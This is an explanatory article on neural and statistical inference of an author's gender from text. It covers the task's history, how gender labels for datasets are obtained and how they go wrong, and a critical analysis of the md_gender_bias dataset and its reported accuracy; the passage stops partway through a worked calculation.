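# Inferring an Author's Gender from Text with Neural Models: Accuracy, Dataset Bias and Harm

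## What author gender inference is and where it came from

Author gender inference is the prediction of a writer's gender from text alone. The input may be a novel, several years of blog posts or a single tweet, and the output is almost always one of two labels, "male" or "female". The task is part of author profiling, the wider task of predicting a writer's traits, such as age or native language, from their writing. In *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text*, Argamon, Koppel and colleagues distinguish profiling, which starts without candidates, from authorship attribution, where an investigator has writing samples from a list of candidates and wants to know which of them wrote a text. Profiling relies on the sociolinguistic observation that groups of people who write in the same language and genre differ in how often they use certain words and constructions. These are average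 differences, and the groups overlap a great deal, so a program that uses them can do much better than chance and still be wrong about many individuals.

### Tasks that resemble it

Guessing gender from a first name is a different and much easier problem than guessing it from prose. A program can look up "Margaret" in a table of birth records and return "female" without using anything Margaret wrote. *Discriminating Gender on Twitter* (Burger, Henderson and colleagues, 2011) measured the gap by training classifiers on different parts of the same users' accounts. The full name alone gave the right label for 89.1% of users, compared with 75.5% for all of a user's tweets together. Combining the name, screen name, self-description and tweets raised the figure to 92.0%. A claim of 92% accuracy on Twitter may therefore reflect access to users' names as well as their tweets. Names can also mislead,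 and Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, give the example of a woman called Alex, whom people may take for a man from her name and for a woman from her appearance.

Identifying the gender of the person a text is about is a separate task from inferring the gender of its author. For example, *Gender Attribution in Causal Beliefs* (2026) used GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, to label whether tweets blamed or credited a male or a female cause. Human annotators confirmed 91% of the "male" labels and 93% of the "female" ones in a sample of 200. The tweets referred to gender explicitly, which partly explains the high figures.

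Measuring sexist content is also a separate task from inferring an author's gender, since both men and women write sexist sentences. The main difficulty is agreeing on what counts as sexist. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) is part of a line of research on how annotators' social attitudes affect the way they label such texts.

Author gender inference is the task of predicting a writer's gender from a text, usually one in which the writer doesn't state it. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a widely used collection of datasets, separates this task from other questions about gender in text. Its ABOUT label gives the gender of the person discussed, so "She sold the company in May" has a feminine topic whoever wrote it. TO gives the gender of the person addressed, as in "Your table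 is ready, sir." AS gives the gender of the writer or speaker, as in "I was the only girl on the team," and is the label that author gender inference tries to predict. A sentence can indicate more than one of these. In the paper's example, "Hey, John, I'm Jane!", the addressee is masculine and the speaker feminine.

Dinan and colleagues use "bias" in that title in a statistical sense, to mean any difference in wording that correlates with gender, whether or not it is offensive. They reason that without such differences, a gender classifier would do little better than chance on text that lacks explicit markers such as "she".

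### Sex, gender and attributed gender

Sex refers to bodily characteristics such as genitalia, hormones and genetics. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or someone of another gender, and self-identified gender is what that person reports when asked. Perceived or attributed gender is what other people take someone to be, and it can vary with the observer and the information available. Everyday usage conflates all of these. Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, notes that surveys commonly ask for "gender" but offer the sex terms "male" and "female" as answers.

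An author's sex can differ from the gender readers perceive in the writing. In *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) used an online game to ask thousands of players to guess the sex and age of Dutch Twitter users from their tweets. One user, a 16-year-old boy, wrote short affectionate messages with heart symbols, and 77% of the 181 players who saw them guessed that the writer was female. The researchers suggest that he had adapted his style to the girls he mostly talked with. A program that labelled him "female" would be wrong about his sex, even though the label matches how most of these players perceived his writing. The study did not record how he identified.

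So an accuracy figure means little unless one knows which of these the label stood for, and the appropriate one depends on the purpose. Dong and Wang would use self-reported gender to measure a wage gap, but perceived gender to study recruiters who judge candidates from online photographs. Sometimes attributed gender is the only kind available. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) has language models assign a gender to writers who do not exist, so it defines gender as the category the model attributes.

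### Reading a score

A classifier is a program that assigns each item to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers fit classifiers to a training set, a collection of texts with known labels, and then test them on a separate set of texts not used in the fitting, because a program can fit peculiarities of its training data that don't appear in other texts. Burger and colleagues' best classifier correctly classified 98.6% of the users in its training set and 91.8% of those in its test set.

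For the Dutch game, Nguyen and colleagues compared the majority guess for each of 200 users with the sex their annotators had recorded.

| | Recorded as male | Recorded as female |
|---|---|---|
| Majority guessed male | 82 | 16 |
| Majority guessed female | 16 | 86 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, which is (82 + 86) / 200, or 84%. Precision for the female class is the share of "female" guesses that are right, 86 out of 102. Recall for that class is the share of female users whom the players identified, also 86 out of 102 because the two kinds of error were equally common. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which falls sharply if either is low. Precision, recall and F1 for the female class are all about 84%.

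The majority baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the more common label. It is 51% in the Dutch sample, where 102 of the 200 users were female, and 54.9% in Burger and colleagues' data, where women made up a larger share. Labeling every user in Burger and colleagues' data female gives perfect recall for women, zero recall for men, and an F1 of about 71% for women, so a classifier that has learned nothing can still get a fairly high F1 for the larger class.

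### From printed books to tweets

The statistical study of authorship goes back at least to the nineteenth century, when the logician Augustus De Morgan reportedly suggested telling authors apart by their average word length. Linguists later looked for differences between women's and men's language, but mostly in speech, letters and student essays. Some expected no differences in formal writing, because it is meant for strangers and lacks the interaction of conversation.

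In *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender* (2002), Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni tested that expectation on the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. In the corpus, 920 documents had labels for both genre and author gender. (Larson later pointed out that the paper does not explain how the gender labels were assigned.) If men had written most of the science and women most of the novels, a classifier could have done well by recognising genre. The researchers therefore used equal numbers of documents by men and women within each sub-genre. That left 566 documents, averaging 34,320 words each, with no more than three by any one author.

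They wanted to classify by style rather than subject matter. Their features were 405 function words, such as "the", "for" and "not", and common sequences of parts of speech, such as preposition, article, noun ("above the table"). Each document became a list *x* of 1,081 relative frequencies. A learning algorithm then fitted a weight to every feature, so that the weighted sum *w·x* would exceed a threshold only for documents by women. After each mistake in training, the algorithm multiplied the weights up or down, with the largest changes for the features most prominent in the misclassified document. The weights of unhelpful features drifted towards zero.

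The method correctly classified 77.3% of documents held out of training, against a baseline of 50%. Training on fiction alone raised accuracy on fiction from 74.5% to 79.5%, and training on non-fiction alone raised accuracy on non-fiction from 79.7% to 82.6%. Later writers quote these results as "approximately 80%". With only sixteen features, accuracy was still 76.8% on fiction and 79.1% on non-fiction.

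Accuracy fell to barely more than 50% when the researchers trained on fiction and tested on non-fiction, or the reverse, though this result is quoted less often. The use of the word "the" helps explain the drop. In fiction, men used it 520 times per 10,000 words and women 418 times, but in non-fiction the figures were 611 and 614. A cut-off learned from fiction would therefore classify most non-fiction as written by men, whoever wrote it.

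In *Gender, Genre, and Writing Style in Formal Written Texts* (2003), Argamon, Koppel and colleagues then examined what the differences were, using 604 documents and just over 25 million words from the same corpus. Men and women referred to things about equally often, but women used more pronouns, especially "I", "you" and "she", while men used more determiners, more phrases like "garden of roses" and, in fiction, more numbers. Following the linguist Douglas Biber, the researchers called the first style "involved", because it brings the writer and reader into the text, and the second "informational". They illustrated the contrast with two articles from one linguistics journal, though the evidence for it is in the counts. Diane Blakemore's article begins with "My aim in this article" and Paul Simpson's with "The main aim of this article".

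Those counts also varied with genre. The features more common in men's writing were nearly always more common in non-fiction, and those more common in women's writing were more common in fiction. Genre made a much larger difference than gender. In the 2002 figures, women's fiction had 809 personal pronouns per 10,000 words and men's had 732, while women's non-fiction had 331 and men's had 291. The method that identified author gender about 80% of the time told fiction from non-fiction 98% of the time.

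Argamon and colleagues were wary of explaining these differences in style, and left open whether they came from socialisation, from what people read, or from something else. Linguists had already disagreed over tag questions ("isn't it?"), which some read as a sign of women's subordination and others as a way of controlling a conversation. Genre is a strong candidate, at least for blogs. *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media* (Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen, 2014) describes a 2006 study by Herring and Paolillo in which the gender differences disappeared within each type of blog.

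By then, blogs had given researchers far more authors to study. In *Effects of age and gender on blogging* (2006), Schler, Koppel and colleagues analysed tens of thousands of blogs containing close to 300 million words. Their group's public collection, Bar-Ilan University's *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, covers 19,320 bloggers in three age groups, with equal numbers of men and women in each. In their profiling article, Argamon and colleagues reported 72.0% accuracy on these bloggers from style alone, 75.1% from content words and 76.1% from both. The style markers were much the same as in printed books. The content words included "software" and "game" for men, and "boyfriend" and "mom" for women. The researchers warned that such words might be artefacts of one collection and make the results better than they would be elsewhere.

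Research on Twitter used shorter texts and more authors. Burger and colleagues obtained labels for about 184,000 users by following links from their Twitter profiles to blogs that stated their gender. Their model was 67.8% accurate with a single tweet per user and reached the 75.5% already mentioned with all the tweets available, 22 per user on average. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, did worse with the same tweets, getting 60.4% of their answers right. That comparison probably overstates the model's advantage, since about a third of the users did not write in English and some workers may not have been able to read the tweets. In the Dutch game, individual players who made at least seven guesses averaged 71% accuracy, and the automatic system reached 69%. By then the task had its own competition, PAN's *Author Profiling 2013*, in which entrants had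 to determine the age and gender of a document's author.

### Who wants the predictions

Researchers who study gender gaps often have records that do not include gender. Some American agencies, including the Patent and Trademark Office, are often legally barred from collecting it. Dong and Wang call predictions "imputation" when they fill in this missing data to describe a disparity across a group rather than to decide something about one person. Researchers seldom need the author's prose for this. According to *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025), most research on gender disparities among scholars matches first names against databases. *Gender Gap in Natural Language Processing Research* (2020) used names this way and acknowledged that doing so excludes people whose names have no strong association with a gender.

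Marketers have a more direct interest in the text. Argamon and colleagues proposed that companies could use blogs and reviews to learn what types of people like or dislike their products. Gender may be an indirect way to learn this. Larson gives the example of a firm looking for independent or athletic customers, which could look for those characteristics without regard to gender.

Police and forensic linguists investigate anonymous threats and disputed messages, sometimes with too many suspects to examine or none at all. Inferring the author's gender might narrow the search, but at the 76% accuracy reported for blogs, it would be wrong for about one author in four. The bloggers had also written 7,250 words each on average, and anonymous notes are rarely that long.

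The newest use is in chatbots. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes implicit personalisation, in which a large language model infers a user's background, including gender, from the wording of their prompts and adapts its answers. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023), a review of research on search and recommendation systems, objects that personalising by gender replaces a user's actual preferences with an assumption about what people of that gender prefer. The effect may be hard to notice in a chatbot. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of such inferences, warns that they can change the tone, length and content of an answer, and that other systems may store them in profiles that users cannot inspect or correct.

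## Where the gender labels come from

Few texts come with a record of the author's gender, so researchers have to get labels for a gender classifier elsewhere. They have taken gender from profiles, inferred it from first names or from the groups and products people follow, asked annotators to guess it, and used the gender of a character that someone was told to play. All of these methods miss some authors and mislabel others. Developers usually train and test on labels of the same kind, so a fault in the labelling can affect both the model and its reported accuracy.

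### Self-report

Larson calls self-identification the "gold standard" because people can usually say what their own gender is and the method respects their answer. In practice, it often means an entry in a website profile. Burger and colleagues took their labels from blog sites where users picked a gender from a drop-down menu, so their data excludes Twitter users without a blog. About 23% of the Twitter users whose blogs they found had given no gender there. These users averaged 18.5 tweets in the sample, compared with 24.1 for women and 20.1 for men.

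To check the labels, the researchers read the Twitter self-descriptions of 1,000 users, looking for obvious gender cues such as "mother to 3 boys". They found cues for 150 users, 136 of whom had also given a gender on their blog. The cue matched the blog in all 136 cases. This is reassuring, but the check covers only people who mention their gender, and 70% of the 150 were women. The researchers also acknowledged that someone posing as another gender might do so in both places.

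Larson complains that studies of this kind did not report which options a site offered or how many users declined to answer. Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting Gendered Web Forms* that a two-option form makes non-binary people pick a wrong answer or stay off the site. Some platforms offer more options. Facebook added a "custom" option with an open text box in 2015, which leaves researchers to decide how to group the answers. In *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions*, Dorn, Mokhberian and colleagues (2023) used the pronouns that Twitter users chose for themselves. This method includes non-binary users, but only those willing to display their pronouns.

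### First names

When a site doesn't ask for gender, researchers often look up the author's first name. Most lookup tools start from a reference list, such as the US Social Security Administration's baby names, and calculate what share of the people with each name are women. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, give the example of Leslie. If 77% of the Leslies in the list are women, each new Leslie has a 77% chance of being a woman. Many researchers then label every Leslie female, which is wrong for the other 23%.

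Even the 77% holds only for people like those in the list. Women make up 56% of the American Sociological Association, but 83% of its section on sex and gender and 33% of its section on mathematical sociology, so using the same list for both sections would probably undercount women in the first and overcount them in the second. The gender associated with a name also varies by place and period. Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that Victory was a male name in American records for 1933, a female one in 2000 and a shared one by 2016.

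Researchers who infer gender from first names must either exclude people with rare or ambiguous names or risk mislabeling them. Bamman and colleagues kept only Twitter users whose first names occurred more than 1,000 times in the Social Security records, which left about 9,000 possible names. Ambiguity was then uncommon, and the median user had a name that was 99.6% associated with one gender. But the filter excluded anyone in the United States with an unusual name. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, describe the problem with labeling ambiguous names. If a tool rates the name Miaoran as 60% female and the researcher labels every Miaoran female, the errors all fall on the Miaorans who are not female. Leaving out people with ambiguous names instead changes who is in the sample. In a database of cancer researchers described in *Inferring gender from first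 names* (2024), 18.1% of authors had no determined gender. Hyphenated Asian names made up 43.8% of that group, compared with 3.8% of the rest.

Lockhart and colleagues surveyed scholars who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, and compared the gender that 19,924 of them reported with the tools' labels. Genderize.io, the most popular tool, mislabelled 4.6% of them overall. It mislabelled women 3.5 times as often as men, and its error rate was 43% for Chinese women, compared with 13% for Chinese men. It mislabelled every non-binary scholar because it can only return "male" or "female".

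The tool mislabelled 57% of transgender scholars, but 92% of those it mislabelled were also non-binary. By these figures, it was wrong about roughly one in ten of the other transgender scholars, though this estimate is uncertain because the survey had only 97 transgender respondents. Name changes also affected the error rate. Among people who had changed their first name, the tool mislabelled 1% of men, 9% of women and 69% of transgender people.

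A newer audit, *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026), found the same geographical pattern. It tested three tools on the names of 11,999 marathon finishers from 137 countries, all of whom had reported their gender to the organisers. The error rates below include the few names that a tool could not classify.

| Tool | All runners | European runners | Asian runners |
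|---|---|---|---|
| NamSor | 4.8% | 0.4% | 12.8% |
| Genderize.io | 8.0% | 2.4% | 17.3% |
| Gender API | 8.7% | 2.4% | 18.6% |

Some errors arise because two Chinese names with different characters, one mostly for women and the other mostly for men, can be spelled the same way in the Latin alphabet. Gender API labelled 12.1% of the women as men and 4.7% of the men as women, so a training set labelled this way would contain a good deal of women's writing marked "male".

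Accepting only confident answers reduces errors but leaves more names without a label. When Sebo and colleagues required 90% confidence from NamSor, wrong answers fell from 4.8% to 1.1% of the names it classified, but 21.7% of runners then had either a wrong label or none. The problem extends beyond East Asia. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that two tools gave different answers for 13.16% of a set of Persian names and 3.48% of a set of English ones.

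Researchers still infer gender from names because they often have no other information about it. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* (2018) recommends asking people their gender, but acknowledges that this is impossible for the authors in a large historical archive. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* (2026) still uses names, while stating that they do not reveal anyone's gender identity. Lockhart and colleagues would not use the method where it lacks a theoretical or ethical justification. Otherwise, they suggest using it to study perceived gender, tailoring it to the population, restricting it to groups for which it is accurate, and preferring totals to individual labels. A researcher counting women in a field can add up the probabilities, so each author named Leslie adds 0.77 to the total. This is less useful for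 training a classifier, which usually uses one definite label per author.

### Groups, products and forums

Delip Rao, David Yarowsky and colleagues (2010), in *Classifying Latent User Attributes in Twitter*, looked for users with an obvious connection to one gender. According to Larson, they started from sources including sororities and fraternities (American student societies for women and men) and hygiene products for each sex. They found about 500 users of each gender. In this data, women used more emoticons, ellipses and drawn-out spellings such as "nooo waaay". The only words strongly associated with men were affirmations such as "yeah".

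Bamman and colleagues object that this procedure built assumptions about gender into the data, because it was bound to find people with very specific kinds of gendered identity. A woman who had nothing to do with sororities or women's toiletries had little chance of being in the sample, and a man who followed his sister's sorority might have been labeled a woman. If sorority members use more emoticons than other women do, the classifier would learn a sorority style as the female style, and a test on users collected in the same way would appear to confirm it. The study's best accuracy, 72.3%, therefore measures how well the classifier separated these particular groups of Twitter users, and may not hold for men and women in general.

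Labelling people by the forums they use has the same weakness. If a researcher labels everyone who posts in a women's health forum as a woman, the labels will be wrong for husbands and male doctors who post there, and the data will lack women who never visit. As with genre in the British National Corpus, a classifier could also distinguish these posts from those in a men's fitness forum by topic alone.

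### Annotators and assigned personas

Human annotators can label almost any author, which makes them useful when profiles and names are missing or unclear. In their blog study, Herring and Paolillo looked through each blog for names, nicknames, explicit statements and "gender-indexical language", or wording that signals gender. Larson notes that they didn't publish their labeling instructions or a measure of how often two annotators agreed. Relying on gender-indexical language is also risky when the labels are used to train a classifier. If annotators mark a blog "female" because it sounds feminine to them, women who write differently get the wrong label, and the classifier learns the annotators' idea of how women write.

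Annotators who see only the text make many mistakes, and pooling their answers helps only a little. Burger and colleagues had five Mechanical Turk workers judge each Twitter user. The majority vote matched the blog profile for 65.7% of users, and giving more weight to the more reliable workers raised this to 67.3%, which would still leave about a third of the labels wrong. Annotators would probably do better with names and photographs, but their labels would still record perceived gender. Gautam and colleagues consider such labels appropriate for research on perception, but criticise studies that treat annotators' guesses as the truth about people's identities.

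Some dialogue collections, including part of md_gender_bias, consist of lines that crowdworkers wrote while playing an assigned character. The label records the character's gender, so it can be assigned without knowing the worker's. If a man plays a queen, for example, his lines are labelled "female". That label is correct for the queen, but the lines show how he imagines a queen would talk, and a model trained on many such lines may learn popular ideas about women's speech.

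### Authors who are neither male nor female

A dataset with only the labels "male" and "female" has no correct label for a non-binary author, so researchers either leave such authors out or mislabel them. The results don't show the mislabeling, because a classifier that repeats the wrong label is scored as correct. Lockhart and colleagues could report a 100% error rate for non-binary scholars only because their survey let people identify as non-binary. According to Rutgers University, a study by Sarah Shugars and colleagues found that all the methods it examined for identifying the gender of online users were flawed and systematically undercounted or ignored non-binary people.

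A third label for ambiguous names doesn't solve this. You et al. called a name "neutral" if at least 10% of the children given it in a particular year were girls and at least 10% were boys. Most of those children will grow up to be women or men, and many non-binary people have names strongly associated with one gender. In a survey cited by Gautam et al., only half of the gender-nonconforming respondents who changed their names chose a neutral one.

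### Larson's advice

Larson advises researchers to say which theory of gender they are using, but does not recommend a particular one. Larson also advises them to use gender only when the research question requires it, to explain how each author got a label, and to respect the difficulties people may have in classifying themselves. A reviewer worried that restricting the use of gender would discourage developers from checking their systems for bias. Larson replied that such a check requires gender as a variable.

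The advice on labels is the most detailed. Researchers who take labels from someone else should find out how they were made and report this as a limitation. Those who take them from a platform should consider who declined to answer, who answered falsely and who had no suitable option. Those who assign labels by hand or with a program should publish the instructions or the code.

In an earlier study of law students' writing, Larson gave participants an empty text box for their gender and received eight different answers. Larson grouped "F", "Fem", "Female" and "female" as "Gender F", and put answers such as "Cis Male" and "Masculine" under "Gender M". This still produced two categories, as Larson admits, but readers could see and criticise how the answers were grouped. Self-report also has a limit, since two people who both write "female" may mean different things by it.

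### How wrong labels change a score

Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of people, and the labels used to test it are right about 95%. Suppose also that the errors are independent, meaning that the classifier is no more likely to be wrong about a mislabelled person than about anyone else. With two possible labels, the classifier agrees with the recorded label when both are right or when both are wrong. The apparent accuracy is

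0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77

or 77%, which is three points too low. Someone who knew the error rate of the labels, and had good reason to think the errors independent, could work backwards: (0.77 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.80.

The score changes if the classifier and the labels tend to be wrong about the same people. If the classifier is wrong about 200 out of 1,000 people and the labels are wrong about 50, the score depends on how many of those 50 are also among the 200.

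| Mislabelled people whom the classifier also gets wrong | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 75% |
| 10 of 50 (independent errors) | 77% |
| 25 of 50 | 80% |
| 50 of 50 | 85% |

A classifier's measured accuracy is too high whenever it repeats more than half of the labels' errors. This is likely when the classifier and the labels are based on the same evidence. If a name list marks an Italian man called Andrea as female, a classifier that uses his name will probably label him female too, and that error will be scored as correct.

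In *Drake or Hen?*, Gombert and Cerquides (2022) labelled Twitter users by combining lists of first names with words such as "father" in users' self-descriptions, and discarded users for whom the votes from names and words tied. They then trained a neural network on the same names and self-descriptions, along with usernames. To keep the network from relearning their rules, they hid the gendered words 80% of the time and hid some of the names. The network's F1 of 91.5% for telling men from women was still measured against labels made by those rules, on users for whom the rules had given a clear answer.

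Audits of tools that infer gender from names have had the same problem. Sebo and colleagues point out that nearly all earlier evaluations took the "true" gender from names, institutions or web pages, and these sources may share the tools' cultural and linguistic biases.

A classifier can learn errors from its gender labels even if it is never given the authors' names. If a name-lookup tool has labelled many Chinese women as men, a classifier trained on their writing may come to associate their style or subjects with men. If it is then tested on other authors labelled by the same tool, the same mistakes would be scored as correct.

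## The md_gender_bias dataset and what a score on it means

The md_gender_bias collection, which Dinan and colleagues released in 2020, uses several of these labelling methods. It consists of eight existing datasets, which they annotated for gender, and a new evaluation set called MDGENDER. A model can score well on AS, the one of its three labels that seems to be what author gender inference requires, without being able to tell men's writing from women's, because none of the AS labels comes from a real author's statement about their own gender.

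### The original purpose

The researchers, at Facebook AI Research, wanted to detect gender bias in text, including chatbots' training data and output. Earlier methods relied mainly on lists of gendered words, such as "sister" and "brother". Dinan and colleagues objected that these lists miss words that correlate with gender without denoting it, and words that become gendered only in context. "Bag", for example, refers to a woman only in an insult such as "old bag". Lists also cannot show whether the gendered wording relates to the person discussed, the person addressed or the speaker. The researchers therefore trained classifiers to label whole sentences separately for ABOUT, TO and AS.

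The possible labels for each question are masculine, feminine, neutral and unknown. "Neutral" covers both non-binary characters and things that have no gender, such as a magic tree. "Unknown" is for text from which a crowdworker could not infer the gender, such as "Hello!". The researchers added the neutral label to include more than two genders, but only the ABOUT data has any neutral examples. The AS data therefore gives a classifier no training examples of lines attributed to a non-binary speaker.

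### The eight sources and their labels

The counts below are rounded. ConvAI2, OpenSubtitles and LIGHT appear twice because they have labels for both the speaker and the person addressed.

| Source | Kind of text | Question | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Biographies | ABOUT | 10 million | 1 million | 1 million | – |
| Image Chat | Chat about photographs | ABOUT | 39,000 | 15,000 | 154,000 | – |
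| Funpedia | Wikipedia sentences in a chattier style | ABOUT | 19,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Conversations about Wikipedia topics | ABOUT | 6,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Yelp | Reviews | AS | 1 million | 1 million | – | – |
| ConvAI2 | Small talk in character | AS | 22,000 | 22,000 | – | 86,000 |
| ConvAI2 | Small talk in character | TO | 22,000 | 22,000 | – | 86,000 |
| OpenSubtitles | Film dialogue | AS | 149,000 | 69,000 | – | 131,000 |
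| OpenSubtitles | Film dialogue | TO | 95,000 | 45,000 | – | 209,000 |
| LIGHT | Fantasy role-play | AS | 13,000 | 8,000 | – | 83,000 |
| LIGHT | Fantasy role-play | TO | 13,000 | 8,000 | – | 83,000 |

For Wikipedia, the researchers found biographies by running a name-recognition program on the page titles. They then counted "he", "she" and "they" on each page and used those counts to assign a gender to every paragraph on it. They labelled Funpedia and Wizard of Wikipedia in much the same way. The method can go wrong when a page isn't about a person. In an example from the dataset card, which documents Dinan and colleagues' data, someone asks whether their partner knows about Krav Maga, a martial art, and the label is "male". Presumably the article uses "he" more often than "she". For Image Chat, a captioning program described each photograph, and the researchers took the gender from the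 caption.

The AS labels came from four procedures. For Yelp, Dinan and colleagues used a gender predictor that Sandeep Subramanian and colleagues had developed in 2018 for research on rewriting text in other styles. They kept only the reviews for which the predictor was very confident. The ConvAI2 lines come from people who were each given a short persona to play. Some personas include a sentence such as "My name is Bob", from which annotators could infer a gender. Annotators also labelled the characters in LIGHT. For OpenSubtitles, the researchers looked for words such as "daughter" in a character's description. If they found none, they checked the character's name against American baby names.

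Yelp reviewers write as themselves, but another program predicted their gender labels. In ConvAI2 and LIGHT, the label describes the character's gender, regardless of who is playing the character. Screenwriters wrote the film dialogue, and the labels don't record their gender, so a classifier trained on it learns how films portray men and women.

To assign the TO labels for film dialogue, the researchers also assumed that each character was speaking to whoever spoke next, or to the previous speaker if nobody did. This will be wrong in many scenes with three or more people.

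For Yelp, ConvAI2, OpenSubtitles and LIGHT, the researchers also filled in ABOUT labels, using a classifier trained on the other four sources. In a ConvAI2 example on the dataset card, the speaker greets someone and mentions chasing cheetahs to stay in shape, without referring to a third person. When the only options were the two genders, the classifier labelled the line as about a man, with a score of 0.65. When "neutral" was also an option, it labelled the line neutral, with a score of 0.45.

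### Random labels and repeated examples

About 80% of the LIGHT lines and 66% of the ConvAI2 lines have an unknown speaker, and Wikipedia paragraphs have unknown authors. To keep this text for training, Dinan and colleagues replaced each unknown TO or AS label with masculine or feminine at random. They switched these labels between epochs (complete passes through the training data).

The random labels teach the classifier to be unsure about such text. If it gives the masculine label a probability of *p*, its penalty is −log *p* when the label is masculine and −log(1 − *p*) when the label is feminine. Over many epochs, each label comes up about half the time, so the average penalty is

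−½ log *p* − ½ log(1 − *p*)

which is lowest when *p* = ½. This is a reasonable way to train, provided nobody mistakes the random labels for information about authors. The researchers left filled-in labels out of their accuracy figures.

The classes were also unequal in size. Wikipedia has about ten masculine paragraphs for every feminine one, so a classifier could reduce its errors by favouring "masculine" in unclear cases. To prevent this, the researchers oversampled the smaller classes, showing the classifier their examples more often until all the classes carried equal weight. They stopped training when the average accuracy across the classes was highest.

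All their classifiers were transformers with the same design and pre-training as BERT. Each one turns the text into a list of numbers and does the same for each possible label. It then multiplies the text's list by each label's list item by item, adds up the results, and picks the label with the highest total. The researchers trained three single-task models, one for each question, and a multitask model that answers all three.

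### How crowdworkers wrote MDGENDER

Because the source labels were noisy, Dinan and colleagues collected MDGENDER as a more reliable test. Pairs of Mechanical Turk workers first held conversations, each playing a persona with a stated gender. They also received part of a Wikipedia biography to talk about, which encouraged them to mention gender.

Workers then rewrote each line to make it very clear that the speaker was talking about, talking to or speaking as a man or a woman. In one example from the instructions, a greeting from someone who has just finished work becomes a remark about having coffee with "my friend and her dog". "My friend" alone would not have been acceptable, because it doesn't show that the friend is a woman. Finally, workers rated how confident another person would be about the gender, choosing "certain", "pretty sure" or "unsure". This rating was meant to separate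 explicit statements from likely guesses. For example, many people would guess that a man said "I just got back from football practice", although women play football too.

The finished set has 785 ABOUT sentences, 793 TO sentences and 767 AS sentences. Of the AS sentences, 396 are labelled masculine and 371 feminine. In one published example, a worker conveyed the speaker's gender by changing "I am a Chef" to "i am a chef and nfl player", and rated the masculine label "certain". Another replaced the name Zachery with Tina. A third added "How about you ma'am?" to a line by a bee farmer called Alexsandro. That sentence is labelled feminine, also with a "certain" rating, but "ma'am" indicates the gender of the person addressed, so the label looks like a mistake.

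The correct answer on MDGENDER is therefore the gender a worker was trying to convey. According to the dataset card, 67% of the workers were men, 18% were women and 0.2% were non-binary, while 14% preferred not to say. If the task assigned genders regardless of the workers' own, men wrote about two-thirds of the "feminine" sentences. Dinan and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unconvincing or idiosyncratic when they perform a gender that isn't theirs.

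This makes MDGENDER a poor test of author gender inference. A classifier that detected only the habits Koppel and colleagues measured in books, such as how often a writer uses "the", might do well on real authors but score close to chance on MDGENDER, because a worker who changes one noun in a sentence leaves most of those habits unchanged. A classifier that treats football as masculine would do well on MDGENDER but mislabel real women who write about playing it.

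### Results on MDGENDER

Each figure below is the average of a model's accuracy on masculine sentences and its accuracy on feminine ones, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| Model | ABOUT sentences | TO sentences | AS sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ABOUT only | 70.43% | 44.44% | 67.75% |
| Trained on TO only | 50.12% | 49.39% | 50.41% |
| Trained on AS only | 46.97% | 57.27% | 78.21% |
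| Multitask | 62.59% | 78.25% | 72.15% |

The best AS result came from the model trained only on that question, which recognised 85.71% of the feminine sentences and 70.71% of the masculine ones, an average of 78.21%. With 767 sentences, chance variation could move this average by about three points either way. The multitask model did worse on AS but had the best average over the three questions. The paper and the dataset card both give that average as 67.13%, but the three scores in the table average 71.0%.

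The TO-only model labelled almost every sentence masculine. It got 99.74% of the masculine ABOUT sentences right but only 0.5% of the feminine ones. On the TO sentences it was meant for, it did little better, with 95.38% and 3.4%. Its accuracy on masculine sentences alone is therefore misleading. Dinan and colleagues don't explain the failure. About 65% of the lines in the three TO sources have an unknown addressee and so had random labels, which may have left the model with too little to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because the multitask model trained on the same labels and reached 78.25%.

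The researchers conclude that single-task models cannot transfer from one question to another, and infer that gender appears differently in each. But in the table, the ABOUT-only model scored 67.75% on AS sentences, less than five points below the multitask model, although it was trained to identify the gender of the person discussed. Its training text came mainly from Wikipedia, where pronouns, names and words such as "actress" reveal that person's gender. Workers who had to make a speaker's gender obvious probably used many of the same words. Much of the AS score on MDGENDER may therefore come from spotting gendered vocabulary anywhere in the sentence.

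### Results on the source datasets

The multitask model did much worse on dialogue that nobody had rewritten to make gender clear. These are its AS results on held-out text from the four sources.

| Source | Masculine | Feminine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 73.92% | 65.08% | 69.5% |
| LIGHT | 51.57% | 65.72% | 58.65% |
| OpenSubtitles | 56.95% | 59.31% | 58.12% |
| ConvAI2 | 44% | 65.65% | 54.83% |

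On ConvAI2, the model correctly classified fewer than half of the lines by masculine characters. The TO results for the three dialogue sources were similar, between 53.63% and 60.2%.

A simple calculation helps to compare these scores with the 72.15% on MDGENDER. Suppose that a share *k* of the sentences contain a cue that the model always reads correctly, and that it guesses the rest by tossing a coin. Its accuracy is then

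*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = (1 + *k*)/2

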